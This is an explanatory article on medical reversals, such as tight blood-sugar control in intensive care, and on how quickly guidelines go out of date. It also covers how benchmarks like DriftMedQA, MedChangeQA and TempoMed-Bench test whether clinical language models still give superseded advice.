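# Keeping clinical language models current when medical evidence reverses

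## Medical reversals and how a language model learns medicine

A clinical language model is a large language model that advises clinicians or patients on diagnosis, treatment or prevention. The term covers both general chatbots and systems built for medicine. These models learn from decades of medical writing, some of which contains advice that doctors have since abandoned because better studies showed it to be useless or harmful. Researchers call such a finding a medical reversal. Keeping a model current means making its answers follow current advice even though the older advice remains in its training text. *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that health systems have begun to use language models for documentation, communication with patients and diagnostic reasoning.

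### Tight blood-sugar control in intensive care

Blood sugar often rises in acutely ill people, whether or not they have diabetes, and patients with high levels die more often than others. That association does not show whether lowering blood sugar saves lives. In *Intensive insulin therapy in critically ill patients*, Van den Berghe, Wouters and colleagues (2001) tested this with a randomised trial in a surgical intensive care unit in Leuven, Belgium. Such a trial assigns patients to treatments by chance, so the groups start out alike and a later difference between them suggests an effect of the treatment.

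The trial enrolled 1,548 adults on ventilators. One group received enough insulin to keep their blood sugar between 80 and 110 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dl), about the level of a healthy person before breakfast. The other group received insulin only once their blood sugar passed 215 mg/dl, and staff then aimed for 180 to 200. In intensive care, 4.6% of the tightly controlled group died, compared with 8.0% of the other group. The benefit came from patients who stayed longer than five days, of whom 10.6% died under tight control and 20.2% died in the other group.

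Professional bodies took this up within a few years. The abstract of the *American College of Endocrinology position statement on inpatient diabetes and metabolic control* (2004) backs "an aggressive management approach" to high blood sugar in hospital. The statement set a limit of 110 mg/dl for patients in intensive care, the medical news service MDedge reported. The American Diabetes Association added hospital targets to its yearly standards in 2005. By 2006, a national movement had begun to treat blood-sugar control as a measure of the quality of hospital care, according to Moghissi, Korytkowski and colleagues in *American Association of Clinical Endocrinologists and American Diabetes Association Consensus Statement* (2009).

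Robert Wachter, a hospital physician at the University of California, San Francisco, thought the push for tight glucose control had rested almost entirely on one unusual result. In the Society of Hospital Medicine's *ICU Glycemic Control* (2009), he noted that two-thirds of the Leuven patients were recovering from heart or chest surgery and that each had their own nurse, while most American units had one nurse for every two patients. Dr Bratzler, a reader who worked on national quality measures, objected in the comments that the only such measure he knew of asked for 200 mg/dl or less after cardiac surgery, a looser limit than any under debate. If he was right, the pressure for tight control came more from professional recommendations and hospitals' own protocols than from national mandates. Intensive care units in Australia and New Zealand never adopted the practice, according to *Glycaemic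 control in Australia and New Zealand*, a comparison of care there before and after 2009.

Further trials meanwhile failed to repeat the Leuven result. The table gives death rates from the larger ones, as Moghissi and colleagues compiled them.

| Patients and year | Number | Deaths, tight control | Deaths, comparison | Deaths counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical, Leuven, 2001 | 1,548 | 4.6% | 8.0% | in intensive care |
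| Medical, Leuven, 2006 | 1,200 | 37.3% | 40.0% | in hospital |
| Intensive care, 2007 | 1,101 | 16.7% | 15.2% | in intensive care |
| Severe sepsis, 2008 | 537 | 24.7% | 26.0% | by day 28 |
| Medical and surgical, 2008 | 504 | 36.6% | 32.4% | by day 28 |
| Medical and surgical, 42 hospitals, 2009 | 6,104 | 27.5% | 24.9% | by day 90 |

The difference is larger than chance would readily produce only in the first and last rows, which point in opposite directions. The last row is the NICE-SUGAR trial, which Finfer, Chittock and colleagues (2009) describe in *Intensive versus Conventional Glucose Control in Critically Ill Patients*. They assigned adults who were likely to need at least three days of intensive care to a blood sugar target of either 81 to 108 mg/dl or 180 mg/dl or less. After 90 days, 829 of 3,010 patients under tight control had died, compared with 751 of 3,012 in the other group,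 or roughly one extra death for every 38 patients under tight control. Severe hypoglycaemia, a blood sugar of 40 mg/dl or below, occurred in 6.8% of the tightly controlled group and 0.5% of the other group.

It is still unclear why the two trials disagree. Finfer and colleagues noted that their patients took most of their nutrition through the gut, while many patients in earlier trials received it through a vein. They also followed more people for longer. At day 28, 22.3% of patients under tight control had died, against 20.8% of the comparison group, a difference too small to rule out chance, so a trial that ended then would have missed the harm. Staff knew each patient's target, which is a weakness of the design, though death is hard to misjudge. Surgical patients had benefited from tight control in Leuven, but in this trial their odds of death under it were 1.31 times those of the comparison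 group (95% confidence interval 1.07 to 1.61). Results for trauma patients and for patients on steroids leaned towards benefit but are also compatible with no effect.

The guidelines changed quickly after NICE-SUGAR appeared in March 2009. In June, Moghissi and colleagues published new advice for the two American bodies, recommending that clinicians start insulin at a threshold no higher than 180 mg/dl, keep blood glucose between 140 and 180, and not aim below 110. Guideline lag, the time between decisive evidence and the revision that reflects it, was under three months.

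Clinicians were slower to change. Niven, Rubenfeld and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of Published Scientific Evidence on Glycemic Control in Adult Intensive Care*, examined 353,464 admissions to 113 American intensive care units from 2001 to 2012. The share of patients with tightly controlled blood sugar rose steadily after the Leuven trial, by a relative 1.7% each quarter, and did not fall after NICE-SUGAR. Episodes of low blood sugar dropped by about a fifth immediately after NICE-SUGAR, so care did change in some way. The measure of tight control is crude, since it relies on each patient's most extreme reading on the first day, and 17.2% of patients already counted as tightly controlled before the Leuven trial was published. Still, if doctors had abandoned tight control, the share should have fallen at least somewhat.

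### Reversal, replacement, narrowing and retraction

*A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) defines reversals as practices that randomised trials have shown to be no better than a prior or lesser standard of care. Tight glucose control fits this definition because it was already in use when a looser target, which takes less insulin and nursing time, turned out to be safer.

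A single trial can mislead, as the Leuven result shows, so Herrera-Perez and colleagues checked their 415 candidate reversals against systematic reviews and dropped 19. A systematic review uses a search method fixed in advance to collect every study on a question, and often pools the results. Pooling does not always settle the question. Moghissi and colleagues cite two pooled analyses of tight control. One, with 8,432 patients, showed no significant difference in deaths, while the other, with 13,567, showed fewer deaths in surgical units only. Someone who trusts the second analysis over the surgical results in NICE-SUGAR could argue that the evidence called for restricting tight control to surgical patients rather than abandoning it.

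In an ordinary replacement, the old treatment worked and a better one came along. For people with both HIV and hepatitis C, Wu and colleagues note, guidelines moved from drug combinations built on ribavirin to newer ones that are safer and more effective. The difference between replacement and reversal matters when a model answers a clinical question, because the old regimen may still be worth giving where patients can't get the new drugs, but nobody should fall back on a practice that a trial has shown to raise mortality.

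Narrowing withdraws a recommendation for some patients and keeps it for others. Guidelines list mirtazapine as a first choice for depression at any age, but a 2011 trial found that neither it nor sertraline, another common antidepressant, worked better than placebo in people with Alzheimer's disease. Herrera-Perez and colleagues count this as a reversal, which it is for those patients, but the advice did not change for anyone else with depression. A model that learned only that antidepressants failed in a trial would be wrong about far more people than a model that had never seen the trial.

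A journal retracts a paper when its findings are unreliable because of error or misconduct. PubMed, the United States government's index of medical papers, shows no retraction notice for the Leuven trial. NICE-SUGAR gave no reason to retract it, because the deaths in Leuven happened as Van den Berghe and colleagues reported them. Filtering retracted papers out of a model's training text would therefore not remove the Leuven paper or its conclusion that holding blood sugar at or below 110 mg/dl reduces deaths.

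### Guidelines and the strength of a recommendation

Most clinicians get their evidence from guidelines. A guideline is a set of recommendations for a defined group of patients. A panel writes it for a professional society or health agency after reviewing the studies. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026), for example, contain 129 statements by a panel of 69 people from 23 countries, and 46 of the statements are new since the 2021 edition.

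A strong recommendation, worded with "recommend", means that nearly all the patients it covers should get the treatment. With a weak or conditional one, worded with "suggest", the decision depends more on the patient's circumstances. Panels grade the certainty of the evidence separately, so a strong recommendation can rest on less certain evidence than a weak one. In the 2026 sepsis guideline, the panel recommends antibiotics immediately in septic shock, ideally within an hour, on evidence of very low certainty, presumably because delay could be fatal. It only suggests balanced salt solutions over ordinary saline, on evidence of moderate certainty.

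Blood-sugar recommendations also vary in strength. *Guidelines on Glycemic Control for Critically Ill Children and Adults* (Jacobi, Honarmand and Bircher, 2024) presents the same society's current guidance. For adults on an insulin infusion, the panel conditionally suggests against a target of 80 to 139 mg/dl, compared with 140 to 200. *SCCM Guidelines on Glycaemic Control for Critically Ill Children and Adults 2024* reports a strong recommendation against tight control in children, for whom the 2012 edition made no recommendation either way. An answer that gives the right numbers but replaces "suggest" with "must" misreports the guideline.

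### How a language model comes to hold medical advice

A language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. Given some text, it computes how probable each possible next token is, a token being a word or part of a word. In training, software runs through an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights so that the tokens which actually come next get higher probabilities. Formally, training maximises the sum, over every position t in the text, of

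log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}),

where x_t is the token at position t and p is the probability that the model assigns to it given everything before it.

That formula has no term for a sentence's date, so the date affects the outcome only when it appears among the preceding words. In a simplified example with invented numbers, a thousand passages contain the words "the target blood glucose in intensive care is", followed by "80 to 110" in 600 passages written before 2009 and by "140 to 180" in 400 later ones. If nothing else distinguishes the passages, the weights that best fit this text give "80 to 110" a probability of 0.6, regardless of when the passages were written.

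Real text offers more clues. Papers since 2009 discuss tight control as a mistake, some passages carry dates, and a model can pick up on both. It may well answer the blood-sugar question correctly. But that success depends on how much people happened to write about the reversal, and many reversals probably attract less comment than NICE-SUGAR did. Wu and colleagues, who use this very trial as an example, argue that models learn from material of different periods without being able to tell its temporal context, and so may treat old and new recommendations as equally valid. (Their tests of seven models bear this out in part, and belong with the other test results.)

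Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its weights alone. It has no field for a validity interval, the period during which a recommendation applied. A database of guidelines could store the 110 mg/dl limit with a start date of 2004 and an end date of 2009, but the weights hold only the combined effect of all the passages that mentioned the limit. The source documents don't supply the end date either, because nobody edits a paper when its advice expires. The PubMed record of the Leuven trial lists NICE-SUGAR under "similar articles" but doesn't indicate that the two trials reached opposite conclusions.

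Training text also stops at a date, called the knowledge cutoff, so a model with a cutoff in December 2025 cannot have the 2026 sepsis guideline in its weights. As practice changes after the cutoff, the model falls further behind. During the COVID-19 pandemic, when infection-control rules changed often, advice could become outdated within months. A cutoff later than a revision doesn't guarantee that the model will reflect the new advice, because a guideline published in the last weeks before the cutoff may appear in a handful of training documents and its predecessor in thousands.

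Developers have two main ways to bring in newer advice. One is retrieval, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. When a user asks a question, software searches a collection of documents and adds the closest matches to the model's input. The model then answers using both those passages and what it learned in training. The answer can follow a guideline published last week, but it can also follow the 2004 position statement if that is still in the collection and matches the question more closely.

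Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Wu and colleagues tried a version called direct preference optimisation, in which each example pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one, and training makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. A developer can use current advice as the preferred answer and superseded advice as the rejected one. This shifts what the model tends to answer but does not necessarily erase the older material, and the weights are fixed again when fine-tuning ends.

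### What a current answer has to contain

Suppose a clinician asks in December 2026 what blood sugar to aim for in a patient on a ventilator. For most adults in the United States, the American Diabetes Association's 2026 standards, as summarized by NEJM Clinician, call for starting or stepping up treatment when at least two readings within 24 hours are 180 mg/dl or above. The association's goal during treatment is still 140 to 180 mg/dl. The Society of Critical Care Medicine compared a slightly different range. The warning against tight control is stronger for children. A personal target might suit patients who have had high blood sugar for years, but the evidence for that is observational and the society has asked for trials. The rationale for the society's 2024 guideline describes "equipoise", or uncertainty among experts, about target levels.

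A clinical language model therefore has to give the advice that currently applies to the patient where they are being treated, and tell the user when that advice is disputed. Its weights contain the 2001 answer, the 2009 answer and a lot of debate over which is right, all without dates attached.

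## Estimating how fast medical advice goes out of date

Developers generally know when a model's training text ends, but they have to estimate how much medical advice has changed since. Some researchers have counted the trials that overturned a practice already in use. Others have tracked guidelines for years and recorded when new evidence made them out of date. People quote the counts more often, but the tracking studies are more useful for judging a model because they measure how long guidelines stay current.

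### Counting reversals

Herrera-Perez and colleagues searched three leading journals, two from 2003 to 2017 and the third from 2011 to 2017, and found 3,017 randomised trials of a medical practice. Of these, 396 (13%) were reversals. But 1,373 of the trials tested something new, and a trial can't reverse a practice that nobody has taken up yet. Among the 1,644 trials of established practice, 24% were reversals. Systematic reviews confirmed 209 of the 396 reversals. For the other 187, nearly half, the reviews were inconclusive or did not exist.

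Prasad, Vandross and colleagues (2013) reached a higher figure in *A decade of reversal*, published in *Mayo Clinic Proceedings*. They read one prominent journal from 2001 to 2010 and found 363 articles that tested an established practice. Of those, 146 (40%) reversed the practice, 138 reaffirmed it and 79 did neither. The 146 reversals make up only 11% of the 1,344 articles on any medical practice, new or old.

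*The frequency of medical reversals* (Haslam, Gill and colleagues, 2021) applied much the same method to three cancer journals. Of 1,542 randomised trials from 2009 to 2018, 64 (4%) were reversals. Only 495 of the trials tested established practice, and reversals made up 13% of those. Doctors had used the reversed practices for a median of nine years before the trial that overturned them, and in one case for 50. Favourable accounts of the practices from those years presumably remain in models' training text.

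In *Evidence reversals in primary care research* (*Family Practice*), Ruchon, Grad and colleagues took 408 trials that editors had summarised for primary-care doctors between 2002 and 2005, and compared the findings with what DynaMed, an online clinical reference, contained on the same questions in 2019. After 12 to 17 years, later evidence had contradicted 35 of the findings (9%) and 359 still held. The raters could not classify the other 14.

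In 17 of those 35 cases the later evidence favoured the treatment. For example, a 2003 trial in 184 children found that the steroid dexamethasone made no important difference to how soon a sore throat stopped hurting, but by 2009 a pooled analysis of eight trials found that steroids brought relief about six hours sooner. Only 18 findings, or 4%, went from positive to negative, the change that would make a doctor stop doing something. Even so, the findings may be less stable than they look, because Ruchon and colleagues counted a finding as not reversed if nobody had tested it again. The editors had also chosen the trials for their sound methods.

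| Count | Reversals | Share of everything examined | Share of tests of established practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues | 396 | 13% of 3,017 trials | 24% of 1,644 |
| Prasad and colleagues | 146 | 11% of 1,344 articles | 40% of 363 |
| Haslam and colleagues | 64 | 4% of 1,542 trials | 13% of 495 |
| Ruchon and colleagues | 35 | 9% of 408 findings, followed for 12 to 17 years | does not apply |

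Much of the spread comes from the choice of denominator. The last column still ranges from 13% to 40%, and the choice of journals probably matters there, since editors of prominent journals like surprising results. The definition of an established practice probably matters too. Haslam and colleagues accepted any documented use outside a trial, however rare. Funding may also lower the cancer count, because a company has little reason to test a drug that already sells. Industry helped pay for 41% of the trials that reversed a cancer practice, compared with 78% of cancer trials generally over a similar period.

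None of these figures is the share of current medical practice that is wrong. Researchers seldom run a large trial of an established practice unless somebody doubts it, which raises the share of reversals. Many other practices never get such a trial, and nobody knows how they would do in one. The 40% covers only practices that researchers chose to test and whose results appeared in one journal, so it does not mean that two-fifths of a model's advice is wrong.

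### How long guidance stays valid

Studies of how long guidance lasts use a method from research on patients' survival. They measure the time from when a guideline or its literature search is finished to when evidence appears that would change it. They count guidance that is still valid at the end of the study as having lasted at least until then.

*Validity of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality clinical practice guidelines* (2001) assessed whether 17 American guidelines were still current, using a literature search and a survey of the panels that wrote them. Seven guidelines needed a major update and six a minor one. Half the guidelines were out of date after 5.8 years. *Lifespan of COVID-19 living guideline recommendations* (McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues, 2024) cites a similar median of five years for guidelines from England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence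 (NICE).

Guidelines take longer to be replaced than to go out of date. Among nine NICE guidelines in *Updated recommendations*, the median time between versions was 7.2 years. The samples differ, but the comparison suggests that a typical guideline may be out of date for a couple of years before its replacement appears.

The systematic reviews that guideline panels rely on last about as long. *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (2007) followed 100 of them. It counted a review as out of date when new trials made a main result gain or lose statistical significance or changed the size of an effect by at least half, or when there was important new information about harm or effectiveness. The median review lasted 5.5 years, but 23% were out of date within two years. For 7%, the new evidence was already available when the review was published, because reviewers stop searching for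 studies well before publication.

A guideline can be out of date on one point and sound on the rest, so a developer needs figures for individual recommendations. Neuman, Goldstein and colleagues (2014) checked 619 of the strongest recommendations in American heart guidelines against the next edition of each guideline. The new editions kept 80.0% of them, weakened or reversed 9.2%, and had no counterpart for 10.8%. One guideline kept only 15.4% of its recommendations and another kept 94.1%. Recommendations based on several randomised trials were kept more often (90.5%) than those based on expert opinion (73.7%).

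Recommendations that disappeared are difficult for a language model to handle because there may be no later passage from which it could learn that the advice is gone. The 80% figure covers the gap between two editions rather than a fixed number of years, so it can't be converted directly into a yearly rate.

An estimated 92.0% of 113 recommendations from four Spanish national guidelines were still valid one year after the original literature search, 85.7% after two years, 81.3% after three and 77.8% after four. The guidelines covered depression, prostate cancer, stroke and childhood obesity.

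A recommendation counted as "valid" if no study had appeared that could trigger an update. Clinical experts and a methodologist agreed poorly on which studies met that test, so the percentages are less precise than their decimals suggest. Of the recommendations, 25 needed updating, but new evidence reversed the direction of only one, on drugs for depression. Most of the important new studies changed the certainty of the evidence. An expired recommendation may need only a different grade or an extra condition, so a model that still gives it is not necessarily giving harmful advice.

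### Guideline lag and the figure of 17 years

A guideline cannot change until its panel has reviewed the new evidence. After the NICE-SUGAR trial, the American diabetes bodies revised their advice in less than three months. Borchert, Wullenweber and colleagues (2025) measured the lag for new cancer treatments in *High-precision information retrieval for rapid clinical guideline updates*, using German guidelines revised between 2022 and 2024. For 22 newly recommended treatments, the mean time from publication to recommendation was 1.7 years when the evidence came from a large phase III (late-stage) trial and three years when it came from smaller, earlier-phase trials. One trial's results took almost 12 years to lead to a recommendation, while a few recommendations came out before the trial results. These averages exclude treatments the panels had not yet recommended.

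Withdrawing a recommendation can take longer than adding one. *Positive single-center randomized trials and subsequent multicenter randomized trials in critically ill patients* covers cases like the Leuven trial, in which one hospital reported fewer deaths and larger trials followed. Guidelines initially backed seven such treatments and have since dropped two. The other five remain as suggestions, even though the larger trials found no difference in deaths. The panels may have had good reasons to keep them, since a neutral trial doesn't prove that a treatment is useless and these are only suggestions. Anyone measuring guideline lag therefore has to decide whether those five cases are long delays or deliberate decisions.

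Older estimates of guideline lag are much longer. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviews 23 papers on research delays. In one of them, the median time from publication to a British guideline was eight years, with a range from 0 to 49. Such estimates often measure the age of the papers a guideline cites. In *Differential research impact in cancer practice guidelines' evidence base*, that age averages 5.8 years for European cancer guidelines and 8.4 for British ones. A guideline that cites a 20-year-old trial may have given the right advice for 18 of those years, so the age of its references is a poor measure of how late it adopted that advice.

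The best-known figure, that research takes 17 years to reach practice, goes back to a 2000 article by Balas and Boren. In *Does the "17-year gap" tell the right story about implementation science?*, Thomson, Zimmermann and Montesanti (2025) found that 77 of 135 recent articles citing Balas and Boren repeated the figure.

Balas and Boren got that number by adding up earlier studies' estimates for separate stages, from the original research to routine use. One of those studies gave a range of 6 to 13 years, and Morris and colleagues calculated that this puts the total between 17 and 23 years. In Balas and Boren's own data, from nine areas of medicine, use of an important finding rose by an average of 3.2 percentage points a year. At that pace, use reaches 50% after 15.6 years (50 divided by 3.2).

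Two other estimates also came to 17 years, but Morris and colleagues point out that they measured different things. One measured the time from a drug's discovery to its sale. The other traced the research behind advances in newborn care through successive generations of papers. The agreement among the three estimates is therefore mostly or entirely coincidental. *Surgical implementation gap*, a study of how surgical trials affected practice in England, found "no such simple message" and reported that committees often had plausible reasons for not following a single trial.

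In *Does It Really Take 17 Years for Clinical Trial Results to Reach Clinical Practice?*, Alper, Dehnbostel and colleagues (2026) describe a plan to trace 159 trial reports on a group of anaemia drugs for kidney disease to the first recommendation that used each one. They chose reports that a guideline had already used, so their result will not cover evidence that guidelines ignored.

The 17-year figure is the wrong one to use for a clinical language model because it describes how slowly doctors adopt something new, while the model's problem is advice that is no longer correct.

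### How long clinicians take to stop

De-adoption, clinicians' abandonment of a practice after the evidence turns against it, varies at least as much as guideline lag. Tight blood-sugar control did not decline in American intensive care units after the NICE-SUGAR trial. By contrast, use of postmenopausal hormone therapy fell rapidly after the Women's Health Initiative, a large trial that showed harms, according to studies gathered in *Towards understanding the de-adoption of low-value clinical practices*. Drug companies substantially cut their promotion of the therapy at the same time, and it was unclear from one of the studies whether patients or doctors had led the change.

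*Impact of trials on clinical practice* follows several treatments at one London hospital, across 1,150 admissions for septic shock between 2005 and 2013. Steroid use fell after the CORTICUS trial. Use of activated protein C, a sepsis drug, stopped after another trial and the drug's withdrawal from the market. Average blood sugar was already drifting upwards before the decisive trial, NICE-SUGAR, appeared, so doctors there seem to have begun loosening control without waiting for it. De-adoption is easy when a drug is withdrawn, but a blood-sugar target stays in a unit's protocols until somebody rewrites them.

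Published de-adoption times also depend on the endpoint researchers choose. *The slow de-implementation of non-evidence-based treatments in low back pain hospital care*, which uses Dutch hospital records from 1991 to 2018, measures the time until 84% of the decline is complete and leaves out the last 16% of clinicians as "laggards". Balas and Boren used 50% as their threshold for adoption. If use of a treatment falls by the same percentage every year, it takes 2.6 times as long to fall by 84% as by half.

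### How much of a model's advice has expired

A simple formula turns these lifespans into an estimate for a model. Suppose that in any short period the same fraction of the still-valid recommendations expires. The valid share then shrinks exponentially, as a radioactive material does, and the half-life T is the time it takes to fall to one half. After t years,

expired share = 1 − exp(−t ln2 / T).

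If a share S of recommendations is still valid after t years, rearranging the formula gives the half-life, T = −t ln2 / ln S. In the Spanish guidelines, 85.7% of recommendations were still valid after two years, so T = 2 × 0.693 / 0.154, or about 9.0 years.

For a model whose knowledge is 18 months old, the expired share is 1 − exp(−1.5 × 0.693 / 9.0), or about 11%. Of 1,000 recommendations that were current at the model's knowledge cutoff, roughly 110 would need review. If one in 25 of those had changed direction, as in the Spanish sample, four or five would now recommend the opposite. This last estimate is little better than a guess because it rests on a single recommendation about depression.

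The 11% includes only advice that expired after the cutoff. It leaves out older errors, such as still giving the 2001 blood-sugar target, which can't be inferred from a model's cutoff date. The estimate also counts advice as outdated before the guidelines change, because the Spanish study treated a recommendation as expired once the new evidence appeared. If guidelines take a year or two to catch up, many of the 110 recommendations would still be in the official documents, and a reviewer who compared the model only with those documents would find fewer errors.

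The formula's weak point is that it assumes a constant rate of expiry, whereas expiry slowed over time in the Spanish figures. Fitting the formula separately to the figures for one, two, three and four years gives half-lives of 8.3, 9.0, 10.0 and 11.0 years. The estimate for the 18-month-old model ranges from 12% to 9%, depending on which half-life the developer uses.

The American guidelines from 2001 deviate in the other direction. With a half-life of 5.8 years, a constant rate would make 35% of them outdated after 3.6 years, but only about 10% were. Perhaps this is because a whole guideline counts as outdated only once enough of it has changed, so most last for a while and then become outdated at around the same time. A constant rate fits systematic reviews well. It predicts that 22% become outdated within two years, and the actual figure was 23%.

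One likely reason for the slowdown in the Spanish figures is that the sample mixes fast and slow topics. Recommendations on fast topics expire early, so those that remain are mostly on slow ones. This mixing also makes an average half-life misleading. In a hypothetical collection, half the recommendations have a half-life of two years and the other half have a half-life of 20 years. After 18 months, 41% of the fast group and 5% of the slow group have expired, or 23% overall. A developer who used the average half-life of 11 years would predict 9%, and would miss that almost 90% of the expired recommendations are in the fast group.

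Advice goes out of date faster in some specialties than in others. Systematic reviews on cardiovascular topics expired at 2.7 times the rate of other reviews, though the estimate is uncertain (95% confidence interval 1.36 to 5.34). McFarlane and colleagues tracked 1,182 NICE recommendations on COVID-19 from March 2020 to August 2022, while staff searched for new evidence every week. The median lifespan was only 739 days, and 335 days for recommendations about drugs. The table applies the formula to these lifespans and to the longer ones.

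| Advice | Half-life | Expired after 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations in four Spanish guidelines | 9.0 years | 11% |
| Systematic reviews | 5.5 years | 17% |
| NICE COVID-19 recommendations, all | 739 days | 40% |
| NICE COVID-19 recommendations on drugs | 335 days | 68% |

The COVID-19 figures overstate how much the medical advice changed. McFarlane and colleagues counted a recommendation as expired when NICE withdrew it, moved it into another guideline or merely corrected a link. Recommendations also expired in bursts, with a quarter of them expiring between day 739 and day 781. Any guideline revision causes a similar burst because a panel replaces dozens of statements on one day, and a smooth curve can't show these sudden changes.

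Developers also can't assume that advice backed by trials will stay current. Such recommendations lasted longest in the American heart guidelines, but in the COVID-19 guidelines, recommendations based on quantitative evidence lasted a median of 321 days, compared with 739 days for those based on the committee's consensus. Trials of COVID-19 drugs were arriving every month, while much of the consensus advice was about how to organise services, which few people were testing. The amount of new research on a question may be a better guide to when advice needs updating than the strength of the old evidence. In the Spanish sample, 18 of the 25 recommendations that needed updating had more new studies than the median.

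## Testing whether a model still holds superseded advice

Developers can use expiry rates to estimate roughly how many recommendations have changed since a model's cutoff, but they have to test the model to find out which ones it still gets wrong. The usual method is to collect pairs of recommendations on the same clinical decision, one current and one superseded, and see which of them the model accepts.

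### Scoring both halves of a pair

To test whether a model still holds the 2001 blood-sugar target, a tester can write two versions of a case about an adult on a ventilator. In one, the doctor plans to keep blood sugar between 140 and 180 mg/dl, and in the other, between 80 and 110. The tester then asks the model whether each plan is appropriate. A model that follows current American guidance should accept 140 to 180 and reject 80 to 110.

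She needs both questions. A model that agreed with every plan would pass the question about the current target without any knowledge of blood sugar, and a model that objected to every plan would pass the question about the old one. If A is the share of current recommendations that a model accepts, and R is the share of superseded ones that it rejects, the combined score is

(A + R) / 2.

A model that always agrees scores 0.5, as does one that always objects or answers at random. A perfect model scores 1.

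Wu and colleagues score models this way in a test called DriftMedQA. They took 195 recommendations from HIV and diabetes guidelines that were current in February 2025 and paired each with an outdated counterpart. A language model then turned each of the 390 recommendations into 11 patient scenarios, for a total of 4,290. Ten of the 11 add a social or psychological complication, such as a patient who has already diagnosed himself.

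GPT-4o accepted 90% of the current recommendations but rejected only 39.5% of the outdated ones. Its combined score of 0.65 was the best of seven models. A test that measured only acceptance would have made it look reliable. Ministral-8B, a much smaller model, rejected 80% of the outdated advice, but its combined score was at most 0.60, so it can have accepted no more than 40% of the current advice. A hospital that compared only rejection rates would have picked a model that rejects most current advice.

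GPT-4o accepted 90% of the current versions and 60.5% of the outdated ones. These add up to 150.5%, so it must have gotten at least half of the pairs wrong by accepting both versions, even though they contradict each other. Wu and colleagues measure this with a conflict ratio, which is the number of pairs in which a model accepts both versions divided by the number in which it accepts at least one. The lowest ratio was 0.34, and larger models did not consistently do better. Testers should report this ratio too, because the same model could approve opposite plans from two doctors.

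The weak point of DriftMedQA is that its outdated items are altered versions of current recommendations. Wu and colleagues moved an age limit from 60 to 70, for example, or swapped one diabetes drug for another. Many of the altered versions were probably never in any guideline, so the test measures whether a model detects a wrong detail, which may differ from whether it still holds old advice. Genuine superseded advice could be harder to reject, because it appeared so often in the training data, or easier, because the training data also included the papers explaining why doctors gave it up. In the published version, Wu and colleagues renamed the test ConflictMedQA and replaced "outdated" with "incorrect", which describes the recommendations better.

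More than a quarter of the pairs differ only in the strength or certainty of the wording, such as "may consider" versus "should recommend". A model that accepts the wrong version of one of these pairs makes a mistake, but seldom a dangerous one. Also, 11 scenarios about one recommendation are not independent tests, so the effective sample size is closer to 195 than to 4,290.

All seven models date from 2024, so their scores are now mostly of historical interest, but the scoring method works for any model. Wu and colleagues also tried combining retrieval with fine-tuning on three small models, and this raised the scores of all three.

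### Changed verdicts in Cochrane reviews

Organisations that revisit the same questions are a source of genuine changes in medical conclusions. Cochrane, an international network that produces systematic reviews, updates many of them as new trials come in. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) collected 16,501 Cochrane abstracts published from 2000 to January 2024. They used a language model to turn each abstract into a question with one of three answers: supported, refuted or not enough information.

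Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 of these questions more than once, and its verdict had changed for 512 of them, a third. Those 512 questions make up a test called MedChangeQA. Two annotators, one of them a physician, checked every label by hand. One question is whether long-term antibiotics help prevent repeated urinary infections in children. In 2011 the reviewers called for larger trials, and by 2019 they had concluded that antibiotics may reduce the risk, perhaps only slightly.

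Eight models released between August 2023 and January 2025 answered the questions from memory. The share of answers that matched the outdated verdict ranged from 32.0% for OLMo 2 to 40.6% for DeepSeek-V3. Vladika and colleagues conclude that all eight rely on outdated knowledge.

The numbers don't support so strong a conclusion. Each question has one latest verdict, one outdated verdict and one that is neither, so a model guessing at random would choose the outdated one 33.3% of the time. Over 512 questions, its rate would usually fall between 29% and 37%. Five of the eight models are within that range. GPT-4o, Mistral 24B and DeepSeek-V3 are above it by at most about three points.

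Even that excess could come entirely from a cautious style of answering rather than from memory. Of the 512 outdated verdicts, 237 were "not enough information", so a model that gave this answer to every question would match the outdated verdict 46% of the time. A model that always answered "supported" would match it 30% of the time.

Every verdict in the test changed, so all 237 questions that started at "not enough information" moved to supported or refuted. Another 160 moved from a verdict to "not enough information". The old and new verdicts contradict each other on only the remaining 115 questions, or 22%. A model that still answers "not enough information" about the antibiotics is out of date, but this is a much milder fault than recommending something harmful.

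The analysis of training text is more useful. OLMo 2's training text is public, so Vladika and colleagues could count how often each review's title appears in it. The average count falls almost steadily from older reviews to newer ones, presumably because other papers and websites have had longer to mention the old ones. The models' average scores on the full set of questions fit this pattern, since they are lower for every year after 2016 than for any year before.

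OLMo 2 gave the smallest share of outdated answers of all eight models, so the imbalance in its training text did not visibly lead to outdated verdicts. Cochrane also often keeps a review's title when updating it, so counting titles can't always show which edition a web page cited. The counts are good evidence that models are trained on more of the older literature, but we need a test in which chance is easier to rule out to learn whether this makes them more likely to repeat its conclusions.

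### Guideline histories

Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, built such a test, TempoMed-Bench, from successive versions of guidelines. They began with 23,195 papers from a free archive of medical articles and used a language model to link each guideline to earlier ones by the same organisation on the same topic. This gave 3,411 guideline histories. Where they had the full text, they extracted recommendations that had changed and discarded pairs of old and new recommendations in which the patients or the decision differed. They turned each of the remaining 721 pairs into a multiple-choice question.

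One question describes a Korean woman with diabetes, a fatty liver, a waist of 87 centimetres and a body mass index of 24.2, and asks how to assess her for obesity under the Korean Society for the Study of Obesity's 2024 guideline. The correct answer is that she is obese, because her waist measurement confirms excess fat. Another option gives the answer under the 2022 guideline, that she is not obese because her body mass index is below 25. Two distractors match neither guideline, and the last option is "I do not know".

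The table gives the share of each kind of answer, with the order and labels of the options varied to cancel out any preference for a position.

| Model | Current | Superseded | Two distractors together | "I do not know" | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% | 2.9% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1% | 16.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 9.0% |
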